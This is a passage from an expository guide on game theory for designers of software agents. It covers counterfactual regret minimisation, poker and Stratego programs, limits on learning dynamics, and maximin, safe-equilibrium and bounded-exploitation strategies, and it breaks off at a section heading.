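The column player moves to tails to avoid a match, the row player follows, and the column player goes back to heads. A designer who stopped at round 9 and deployed the row player's current strategy would have an agent that always shows tails and loses every round to an opponent that notices. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) states that average play can have strong guarantees while actual play is periodic or even chaotic.

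The designer should therefore deploy the average strategy. In games with several moves, calculating it correctly means weighting each version of the agent by how often it reaches a given situation. Suppose one version always reaches a situation and then bets, while another reaches it a tenth of the time and then passes. Their average strategy bets there with probability 1/1.1, or about 0.91, not one half. With neural networks, the designer can play the average strategy by picking one saved version at random before each game. Averaging the networks' internal weights doesn't average their strategies. A common sign of cycling is a new version that beats its predecessor and loses to older ones.

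Some methods bring the current strategies to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Milionis and colleagues mention optimistic mirror descent and the extragradient method, in which a player adjusts to both the last round and a forecast of the next.

### Games with hidden cards

In poker, a pure strategy is a plan for every possible hand and sequence of bets, so there are too many for a program to keep a regret total for each one. Zinkevich and colleagues solved this problem in 2007 with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs regret matching separately in each information set. An information set is a group of states that the player can't tell apart, such as all those in which it holds the same cards and has seen the same bets.

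Here is the calculation for one decision in a three-card game with a jack, queen and king. Each player puts 1 in the pot and gets one card, and the higher card wins. The player has the queen, and the opponent has just bet 1 more. Folding loses 1, while calling wins or loses 2. The opponent always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack. The player currently calls half the time.

1. Find how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to lead here. This is 1/6 with the opponent holding the king and 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 with the jack.
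2. Weight the payoffs by these probabilities. Calling is worth −2/6 + 2/12 = −4/24, and folding is worth −(1/6 + 1/12) = −6/24.
3. Compare each with the current mixture, which is worth −5/24. The total for calling rises by 1/24 and the total for folding falls by 1/24.

The weights leave out the player's own probability of reaching the situation. If they included it, a player that had stopped using some line of play would never find out that it could do well there by playing better.

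Zinkevich and colleagues show that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets in its separate information sets. With N information sets, at most n actions in each, and payoffs that span a range of Δ, this gives an average regret of at most NΔ√(n/T) after T rounds. Two copies of the program that play each other therefore approach an equilibrium. The result requires a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall.

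They tested the method on limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. They cut this to 1.65 × 10¹² states by grouping similar hands. After 2 billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability in the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The general bound on regret was more than a thousand times the entire range of payoffs. They proved a tighter bound for poker, but a designer should measure exploitability where possible instead of relying on a bound. Their measurement didn't cover opponents who exploit differences between hands that the program treats as the same.

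### Poker and Stratego programs

Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin closed that gap in January 2015 with Cepheus, which plays limit hold'em without grouping hands. They used CFR+, a faster variant that resets negative totals to zero after each round, so the program starts using an action again as soon as it begins to do well. The computation ran for 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. In the full game, Cepheus was exploitable by just under one thousandth of a big blind per hand, so little that someone who played perfectly against it for a lifetime couldn't be statistically confident of being ahead. The researchers used the current strategy instead of the average because the current strategy's measured exploitability had also fallen almost to zero, although no theorem guaranteed this.

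No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, is far too large for this approach. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus had three parts:

- A "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game, computed in advance with Monte Carlo CFR. This method samples parts of the game in each round, and *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes it as the most popular choice when a full pass would take too long.
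- A solver that recalculated the rest of the hand in more detail during play.
- A process that ran overnight and filled in responses to bet sizes that the opponents had used and the blueprint lacked.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a margin very unlikely to be due to luck. The result shows that Libratus was stronger than these four players, but it doesn't measure exploitability.

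Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Computing its blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server and cost about $150 in cloud computing. During play it searched a few moves ahead and assumed that each player could then continue in any of four ways. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. This is good evidence that it was winning, though weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Pluribus had no theoretical guarantee of success, because CFR may not approach an equilibrium with six players, and even an exact equilibrium strategy could lose if the other players didn't play their strategies from the same equilibrium. Its results show that the method can still work in practice against strong players who don't collude.

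Stratego is harder in a different way, because each player hides the identities of 40 pieces and a game can last hundreds of moves. In 2022, Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind published DeepNash, which learned without search. They stopped its strategies from cycling by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, letting play settle, and updating the reference. DeepNash won 84 per cent of its games against expert human players on an online platform. In November 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a much stronger program, Ataraxos, which combined self-play with search during the game. It beat Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players of all time, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

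Another study from 2025 supports these programs' move away from CFR. Max Rudolph and colleagues compared ways of training neural networks in games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Methods based on CFR did no better than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well. A designer with a large zero-sum game may therefore want to try a policy-gradient method first, as long as the tests include an opponent trained to exploit the agent.

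### Low regret in general-sum games

When all the players in a general-sum game have low regret, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a rule for giving players linked recommendations, under which no player would gain by ignoring its recommendations and always using one fixed action, if the others kept following theirs. If the rule picks the combination a with probability z(a), then for every player i and every action b

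Σ z(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ z(a) uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)

Let z(a) be the share of rounds in which the players used the combination a. The inequality then means that player i has no regret, so if player i's average regret is ε, the inequality holds to within ε.

In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, each player must also do best by following each recommendation after hearing it. The coarse version is much weaker. Suppose two agents each get 1 if they use the same channel, 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. Each can also pay a fee of 0.4 that buys nothing. Under one rule, a fair coin flip determines the channel, and both agents are told to use it and pay the fee, so each gets 0.6. An agent that instead committed to one channel without paying would match only half the time and average 0.5, so the rule is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet paying the fee makes an agent worse off whatever the other does, so no Nash equilibrium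 includes it. The rule isn't a correlated equilibrium either, because an agent told to use channel 1 and pay would do better to use channel 1 without paying.

To rule out such behaviour, a learner can track, for each pair of actions a and b, how much it would have gained by using b every time it used a. Hart and Mas-Colell's original version of regret matching works this way and leads to correlated equilibria. The simpler version above guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum games, although Neller and Lanctot credit it with the same result as the original. Low regret alone doesn't remove actions that are always worse than some alternative, so a designer can check training records for them.

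### Learning rules that fail

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave an early example of learning that never settles. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to how often the opponent has used each action so far. These frequencies converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but not in Shapley's game, which is like rock-paper-scissors except that draws and losses both pay 0 and a win pays 1. In its only equilibrium, both players choose evenly among the three actions, and each gets an average payoff of 1/3.

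Suppose one player is using rock and the other paper. The first player eventually switches to scissors, the second then switches to rock, and so on through the six combinations in which somebody wins. Each combination lasts longer than the previous one by a roughly constant factor, so the latest one always makes up a large share of the history and even the averages never settle. The players together get 1 per round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium, so the failure to converge doesn't hurt them here. Shapley's example rules out fictitious play as a general method for reaching equilibrium, but some other rule might have worked.

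A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with only one equilibrium.

One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium, each player chooses its first action half the time.

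1. Move player 1 slightly away from 1/2 and leave the others there. This is the exact equilibrium of another game, in which only player 3's payoffs are slightly different, because player 1's probability has to keep player 3 indifferent.
2. A rule that converges in that other game must leave player 1 where it is. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must leave it there in the original game too.
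3. Player 1's own displacement therefore produces no pull back towards 1/2, and neither does player 2's or player 3's. In the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium, the diagonal entries are all zero.
4. The eigenvalues of that matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero. A stable equilibrium of the kind they require needs every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, and these can't add up to zero.

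The theorem covers deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to the players' current strategies. It doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so better reasoning within these limits wouldn't help. Uncoupled rules can still converge in two-player zero-sum games, where players can infer their opponent's payoffs from their own. They can also reach correlated equilibria in every game, or stay near a Nash equilibrium most of the time without settling there.

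Random experimentation also helps players reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can guarantee that they eventually reach a pure equilibrium if one exists. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies an even simpler rule, in which each player sometimes switches to a best response to the last round and otherwise repeats its action. No rule this simple works in every game with a pure equilibrium and no ties, but this one works in almost all such games when there are many players relative to the number of actions. A random search may still take far too long to be useful.

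### A loop of equilibria

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem leaves open whether players who know everyone's payoffs could always converge to a Nash equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that in at least one game such players can't, under a demanding definition of convergence.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
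| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top–Left is an equilibrium where the column player is indifferent between Left and Right. The column player can gradually shift probability to Right, and the players remain in equilibrium all the way to Top–Right. The row player can then shift to Middle. Continuing through Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Left leads back to Top–Left, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

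The theorem applies to learning rules that are continuous and deterministic, and that leave the players' strategies unchanged at every equilibrium. Convergence means that some continuous measure of distance from equilibrium falls whenever the players aren't at an equilibrium, and is the same all along the loop. A rule that converged in this sense would continuously shrink the whole space of strategies into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible, because the loop encloses a hole and the space of strategies has none.

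The game is exceptional because tiny changes in its payoffs would break the ties that create the loop. Milionis and colleagues extend the result to a range of nearby games and to approximate equilibria, with ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But the extended version assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium, even when they could still gain a little. Neither version applies to rules that use randomness.

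Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem still allows players to reach equilibrium in a game without such ties, since they could pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But finding the direction is difficult. If a program could quickly calculate one step of this rule, a designer could search along the line of that step and find an equilibrium in polynomial time. That would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, the class of search problems that includes finding an equilibrium.

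They also consider any rule with a progress score that improves at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If a program could always calculate both the step and the score quickly, finding an equilibrium would be a form of local search, in which one keeps making improvements until none remains. PPAD would then equal CLS, a complexity class that most researchers believe is smaller. A designer therefore shouldn't expect to find a training method for arbitrary games with a simple progress score of this kind.

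Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the score makes no difference, and that a convergent rule with quick steps can exist for all games only if PPAD problems are easy. The conjecture remains open, and known hardness results don't settle it because each step could be quick but the rule could still need exponentially many. Biggar and colleagues also show that a proof would need new methods, since a program that observes only a limited number of a rule's steps can't tell whether the rule converges.

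For learning that doesn't settle, *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes predicting the set of points to which the process can return if it gets arbitrarily small nudges along the way. This set includes cycles as well as resting points, but it can be a weak prediction. In matching pennies, under a standard model in which better-than-average actions gain probability, the set includes every combination of strategies.

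### Learners that predict their opponents

The rules above respond to payoffs or past frequencies, but a more sophisticated player could form beliefs about its opponent's whole strategy, including how the opponent reacts to what it sees. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose a best response. The main assumption is that their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that no player gives zero probability to anything that can happen.

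This requires some coordination before play starts, because each player's beliefs have to allow for the strategies that the others' beliefs lead them to use. Fictitious play shows how the assumption can fail. A player using it assumes that the opponent draws its actions from the same fixed probabilities in every round. In Shapley's game, both players wrongly believe this, so they never learn to predict the ever longer runs in each other's play. John Nachbar later showed that it is often impossible for players both to learn one another's strategies and to respond optimally after every possible history.

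Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts Kalai and Lehrer's argument to language models, which don't reliably choose the best action given their beliefs. Each of Kang's agents picks one possible opponent strategy at random, using the probabilities it assigns to them, and best responds to that strategy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this lowers its expected payoff, compared with choosing the best action given its beliefs, by at most the probability that two independent picks differ. An agent that gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 loses at most 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, and this limit shrinks as the agent becomes more certain.

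Kang proves that such agents' play eventually comes close to an equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Everyone observes every action. In the main version they also know the payoffs, while an extension lets each agent learn its own from noisy results.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's real one, and experience eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response.
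- The agents carry out the plans that this procedure selects.
- The game isn't like matching pennies. For at least one player, committing to some pure action and letting the others best respond must yield at least as much as the others could hold that player to by mixing. In matching pennies the first amount is −1 and the second is 0, for both players.

The excluded games include zero-sum games in which regret matching works well, so the two approaches partly complement each other. In an open market, the assumption about the list is the hardest to meet, because an opponent may run a program that nobody else has thought of.

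Kang tested two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, in five repeated games with 20 runs each. When the model predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, play in rounds 190 to 200 always matched some equilibrium. This standard was easy to meet, since mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counted. In a second test, the prompt described a cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. Agents using the full procedure followed the cooperative path at least 99.5 per cent of the time in every game, while agents predicting one move ahead never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, the rate for the full procedure fell to between 73 and 79 per cent.

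These results support the claim that planning ahead can sustain cooperation. They provide little evidence about models that meet without preparation, because the agents were copies of one model, the experimenter supplied the list of strategies, and separate code simulated the candidate responses and chose the best. A designer who wants to rely on the theorem should test the agent against opponents whose strategies are not on its list. If the agent's predictions don't improve with experience, the grain-of-truth assumption has probably failed.

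## Guarding against players who do not play their part

An agent that plays its part of an equilibrium may still meet players that don't play theirs. Those players may have bugs, follow a different equilibrium, have payoffs that the designer guessed wrongly, or overlook some of their own options. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's expected payoff still can't fall below the value of the game. In other games, the agent can count on its equilibrium payoff only if the others play their parts.

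In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) treats the risk that other players won't play their part as a serious objection to designing agents around equilibrium. He wants a program to secure a good payoff without relying on anyone else's rationality, and he shows that this is sometimes possible. He starts from a game in Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985).

### Aumann's game

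| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The only equilibrium is mixed. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player earns 4 − 2q from Top and 6q from Bottom. These payoffs are equal at q = 1/2, where both are 3. The row player must also play Top and Bottom with probability 1/2 each to keep the column player indifferent.

This mixture earns the row player 4 against Left but 2 against Right, so it guarantees only 2. The column player gets 3 from either action, so it would lose nothing by always choosing Right. If the row player instead chooses Top with probability 3/4, it earns 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 against Left and 0.75 × 4 = 3 against Right. This is its maximin strategy, and it guarantees the equilibrium payoff of 3 whatever the column player does.

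Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" in such a case, and John Harsanyi had already argued for maximin in the 1960s. The usual reply is that two maximin players are not best-responding to each other, so a guide that recommended maximin to both would give each a reason to ignore it. The column player's maximin strategy is to choose Left with probability 1/4, and the row player could earn 3.5 against it by always choosing Top. Against the row player's maximin strategy, the column player could earn 4.5 by always choosing Left.

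The reply is convincing for someone who publishes a guide or forecasts behaviour. It matters less to the designer of the row agent, which still gets 3 if the column player switches to Left. The designer gives up only the chance of earning 3.5, and taking that chance would lower the agent's guaranteed payoff to 2.

Two maximin players can do better than two equilibrium players. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) describes a three-by-three game in which each player gets 5.75 in equilibrium but 6.125 when both play maximin. The maximin strategy also guarantees a player at least 5.5 whatever the other player does, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2.5.

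Neither maximin nor equilibrium predicts people's choices well in games like Aumann's. Morgan and Sefton (2002) tested two such games in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* and found that neither concept explained more than 53 per cent of choices. A designer who expects human opponents therefore shouldn't count on either to predict their play.

### How much safety costs

An equilibrium never pays a player less than its safety level, because the player could otherwise gain by switching to its maximin strategy. Tennenholtz asks how much more the equilibrium pays. For games with two players and two actions each, he proves that a player's safety level equals its payoff in some equilibrium if three conditions hold:

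- Neither player has an action that is at least as good as its other action whatever the opponent does, and sometimes better.
- A player's two actions never give it the same payoff against the same action of the opponent.
- The player's maximin strategy mixes both actions.

Tennenholtz solves the equations for both strategies, but there is a shorter argument. Under the first two conditions, the game has an equilibrium in which both players mix. The opponent's equilibrium strategy makes the player indifferent between actions, so the player's maximin strategy earns the equilibrium payoff against it. A maximin strategy that mixes two actions also earns the safety level against everything the opponent can do, so the equilibrium payoff must equal the safety level. Pruzhansky (2013) reports in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* that the result extends under fairly general conditions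 to larger games with an equilibrium in which every player uses all of their actions.

The earlier game with fast and slow service providers meets the conditions. An agent that chooses the fast provider with probability 2/5 guarantees itself an expected payoff of 3.6, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. If it plays its mixed equilibrium strategy instead, choosing the fast provider with probability 4/5, it guarantees itself only 3.2. The game also has equilibria in which an agent gets 6 or 4, but the theorem doesn't guarantee those payoffs.

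Tennenholtz also gives a game in which the maximin strategy is pure and the theorem fails.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

The row player's maximin strategy is to always choose Bottom, which guarantees 50. Its payoff in the only equilibrium is 52, but this is weaker evidence against maximin than it looks, because Bottom also earns 52 when the column player plays its equilibrium strategy of choosing Left a fifth of the time. The row player's equilibrium strategy, an even mixture, guarantees only 45, and it earns more than Bottom only if the column player chooses Left more than a fifth of the time. If the column player finds out that the row player always chooses Bottom, it will choose Left, and the row player will get 60.

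When there are many agents, an agent can sometimes guarantee itself only slightly less than its equilibrium payoff, whatever the others do. Suppose n agents choose between the two providers, and each provider's users share its capacity equally. The fast provider has a capacity of 6 and the slow one has a capacity of 4. In equilibrium, about 60 per cent of agents use the fast provider and everyone gets about 10/n. An agent that always uses the fast provider gets only 6/n if everyone else uses it too. An agent that uses it with probability 2/5 does worst when the others split evenly, and still gets about 9.6/n on average.

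For large n, Tennenholtz proves that a strategy of this kind guarantees at least 8/9 of the lowest equilibrium payoff whenever the slow provider is at least half as fast as the other. If the slow provider can be slower than that, the guarantee is 3/4. Again, the safe strategy isn't an equilibrium, because if all the agents used it, the slow provider would have 60 per cent of the users, and any of those users would gain by switching to the other provider.

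Some settings have no safe strategy worth using. Tennenholtz reports that in auctions for advertising slots where the bidders know one another's values, the share of the equilibrium payoff that a bidder can guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of bidders grows. A bidder can guarantee more when bidders know only their own values and the distribution of the others'. If values are drawn uniformly, the guaranteed share is either about 37 per cent or nearly half, depending on how quickly clicks fall off from one slot to the next.

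### When maximin is too cautious

Suppose two warehouse robots can lift a heavy pallet together or carry small boxes separately.

| | Other lifts | Other carries boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lift** | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **Carry boxes** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The maximin strategy is to carry boxes, which guarantees 1. Lifting is better whenever the other robot lifts with probability above 1/10. If the other robot lifts 90 per cent of the time, lifting earns 9 on average, so the maximin robot gives up 8 to protect itself against a partner that could harm it only by also harming itself.

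The safety level of 1 equals the payoff of the game's worst equilibrium, in which each robot lifts a tenth of the time. A designer should compare the safety level with the payoff of the equilibrium the agents would otherwise be likely to reach.

One destructive option can make maximin useless. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) begins with a game like Aumann's in which the row player can guarantee 3. It then gives both players an extra action that earns its user 0 and makes an opponent who doesn't use it lose a tiny amount. The row player's maximin strategy is now to use the extra action, which guarantees 0, even though the column player would have to give up an expected payoff of 4 to do such slight damage. Software agents often have such options, since almost any protocol lets a participant disconnect halfway through.

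Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, proposes the optimin criterion as a less pessimistic alternative. Players judge a tacit agreement by the least they would get if each of the others either kept it or broke it in a way that benefits them. An agreement meets the criterion if no other agreement raises one player's worst case without lowering another's. Here is his example, with all payoffs divided by five.

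| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 20, 20 | 20, 21 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 21, 20 | 19, 19 | 0, 42 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 42, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is Bottom–Right, which gives each player 1. If the players agree on Top–Left, the column player could gain by moving to Centre, but the row player would still get 20. Moving to Right would lower the column player's payoff by 20, so the criterion does not cover that move. This is a weakness because an opponent may think one step further. If the column player expects the row player to break the agreement by choosing Middle, it will choose Right, expecting to get 42. A row player that kept the agreement then gets 0.

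### Coalitions and faulty players

In an example from Halpern, n agents are bargaining. If they all stay at the table, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no group can gain by leaving together. But if one agent crashes, the agents that stayed get nothing. If each of the others crashes independently 1 per cent of the time, an agent that stays gets an average of 2 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. With 70 or more agents this is below 1, so an agent does better on average by leaving.

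Two requirements separate these risks. Resilience goes back to work by Robert Aumann in 1959, and Ittai Abraham and colleagues added immunity in 2006.

- Resilience: a set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by changing strategies together.
- Immunity: it is t-immune if players who keep their strategies are no worse off when up to t others do something else, for whatever reason.

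Everyone staying at the table is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune. A Nash equilibrium only has to be 1-resilient. Suppose each player picks 0 or 1, and everyone gets 1 if all pick 0. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching to 1 together.

Many games, however, have no set of strategies with more resilience or immunity than an ordinary equilibrium. A trusted mediator can sometimes help. For example, when some of a general's soldiers may be traitors, a mediator can pass the general's order to all of them so that the loyal ones still act together.

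Players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves if there are more than 3(k + t) of them, so guarding against one selfish deviator and one faulty player takes at least seven players. Three are enough for an approximate version if the players have limited computing power and can use cryptography and a public system for verifying keys.

Resilience and immunity are properties of the whole set of strategies, so the designer of one agent usually can't create them. The designer can still test for a lack of immunity by making each of the other agents fail in turn and recording how much the designer's own agent loses.

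### Allowing for hostile players

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, looks for a compromise between equilibrium and maximin. The designer chooses a probability ε that the opponent will try to minimise the agent's payoff. Otherwise, with probability 1 − ε, the opponent best-responds to the agent. The agent plays a best response to this combined behaviour. (Here ε is a probability of hostility and has nothing to do with the error in an approximate equilibrium.)

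A safe equilibrium always exists. The proof splits each side into a rational player and a hostile one and applies Nash's theorem to the resulting four-player game. Computing a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when ε is below 1, but it is practical for small games. Ganzfried's exact method took less than a second on average with two players and 20 actions each, and almost eight minutes with three players and five actions each.

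His first example is Chicken, where two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each swerves with probability 0.9. A hostile opponent always drives straight. When ε is below 0.1, the safe equilibrium still has the agent swerve with probability 0.9, because the opponent drives straight less often when rational, which keeps the total probability of driving straight at 0.1. When ε is above 0.1, that total exceeds 0.1 even if the opponent always swerves when rational, so the agent always swerves.

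The assumption that other opponents will compensate for hostile ones is questionable. If 5 per cent of opponents are hostile and the rest still drive straight a tenth of the time, the agent meets an opponent driving straight 14.5 per cent of the time. Swerving then earns −0.145 on average and driving straight earns −0.595, so the agent should always swerve even though ε is only 0.05.

In Ganzfried's other example, the row player defends one of three targets and the column player attacks one. The table shows the strategies he reports for different ranges of ε and the lowest expected payoff each strategy could yield, given the payoffs in his example.

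| Range of ε | Probabilities of defending the targets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 0.314** | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | −3.06 |
| **0.314 to 0.569** | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | −1.77 |
| **0.569 to 1** | 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | −0.96 |

The top row is a Nash equilibrium strategy and the bottom row is the maximin strategy. The row player's equilibrium payoff is also about −0.96, so the maximin strategy guarantees about the same payoff that the equilibrium strategy gives only if the other player plays their part. A designer who had calculated the safety level first would not have needed to choose ε. The choice between the two strategies matters more in Chicken, where always swerving guarantees −1 and the mixed equilibrium payoff is −0.1.

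### Allowing for mistakes

Players who make mistakes usually avoid the most expensive ones. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its most common form, a player chooses action a with probability

exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff from a, the sum covers all the player's actions, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In equilibrium, everyone's expected payoffs take account of everyone else's mistakes.

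Suppose the row player in matching pennies earns 3 from a match on heads, while all the other payoffs stay at 1 or −1. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player still shows heads half the time, because its mixture depends only on the column player's payoffs. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, the row player shows heads about 60 per cent of the time and the column player about 40 per cent. Against a row player who does this, the column player earns about 0.07 per round from its Nash strategy of showing heads a third of the time, and 0.2 from always showing tails.

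The model offers no guarantee. A column player that always shows tails loses 1 per round if the row player starts always showing tails too. The designer also has to estimate λ from records, and an estimate from one game may not fit another. If the designer measures payoffs in cents instead of dollars, λ must be a hundred times smaller to give the same predictions.

Some behaviour doesn't fit any value of λ. With two actions, the model never makes the worse one more likely than the better one. But in the earlier lookup experiment, Fable 5 nearly always chose an action that slightly lowered its own payoff. An agent that behaves like this probably has goals that the designer's payoffs leave out, and adding random mistakes to the model won't fix that. A systematic bug can also make a program choose a much worse action every time.

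### Exploiting an opponent with a limit on losses

A designer who has records of an opponent's behaviour can aim for more than protection. In the zero-sum game worked through earlier, Up earns 3 against Left and −1 against Right, while Down earns −2 and 1. Choosing Up with probability 3/7 guarantees an average payoff of 1/7 (about 0.143), the value of the game. If the designer accepts a guarantee 0.1 lower, the agent can choose Up with probability 0.479, which raises its average payoff against an opponent that always chooses Left from 0.143 to 0.393. If the designer is right about the opponent, the agent gains 2.5 for each unit of guarantee it gives up.

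Large games need a more systematic method. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced the restricted Nash response in 2007. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains, this is the agent's strategy in an equilibrium of a modified game. In that game, the opponent must follow the designer's model of it with probability p, and otherwise it can choose any strategy. The agent doesn't know which case applies. The restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

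A compromise can be very favourable. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) report results from Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used in research. Against one weak opponent, the response at p = 0.5 captured 46 per cent of the gain from a full best response, with only 6 per cent of its exploitability.

Their own method checks every strategy before using it:

1. The agent counts the opponent's actions in similar situations and calculates confidence intervals for their frequencies.
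2. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. Its model of the opponent then uses the end of the interval closest to equilibrium.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
4. It calculates the exploitability of each complete strategy in the original game and uses only one that stays within a fixed budget.

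An error in the model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its exploitability above the budget. In tests against 24 scripted opponents, the method eventually gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for proof that exploiting the opponent was profitable. A simple mixture of equilibrium and best response, based on the same data, had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, 13.6 times the budget. In a larger version of the game, short matches often provided too little evidence to confirm any weakness in the opponent.

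The budget applies to each hand. If the agent never adjusted, an opponent that pretends to be weak and then changes its play could win up to 0.15 chips per hand on average, or 150 over 1,000 hands. Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2015 that an agent can avoid an overall loss by varying the budget so that it risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Moves made to learn about an opponent also need a limit, and *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same lower bound to them.

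These guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games, and Li and Huang's check requires a game small enough to compute an exact best response. In general-sum games, designers can use the safety level as the reference point instead of the value of the game. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) lets the designer set a confidence in the prediction and an acceptable loss. For repeated games, *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) requires an agent to approach the best-response payoff against a chosen class of opponents and at least its safety level against all others.

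### A rule for choosing

The designer should start with the safety level, because linear programming can find it from the agent's own payoffs alone. With several opponents, the linear program needs a constraint for each combination of their actions.

1. If the safety level is close to the payoff of the equilibrium that the agents would probably reach, use the maximin strategy. Aumann's game and the crowded service providers are cases of this kind.
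2. If it is much lower, find out what the others would have to do to cause the worst case. If that would hurt them too, and faults are rare enough, play the equilibrium strategy. For the warehouse robots, "rare enough" means that the partner lifts more than a tenth of the time.
3. If hostile players or faults are a real possibility, calculate safe equilibria for several values of ε and check each strategy against opponents that don't compensate. Choose one that holds up across the plausible range.
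4. If there are good records of the others' behaviour, respond to those records but set a limit on the loss if they change. Use a quantal response model only if their expensive mistakes are rarer than their cheap ones.
5. If the designer also controls the rules, change them so that one failure or a small coalition can't ruin everyone else's payoff.

After deployment, the designer should compare the agent's average payoff with its safety level. If the average stays below that level for longer than chance can explain, the agent would have done better with its maximin strategy, whatever the other players were doing.

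## When the players are programs

Software often violates three assumptions that game theory usually makes: that working out a strategy takes no time or memory, that players can't inspect one another's strategies, and that each player decides separately. A program takes time and memory to run, other programs may be able to read its code, and its opponent may be a copy of it. Each of these differences can change which strategies form an equilibrium.

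### Thinking has a price

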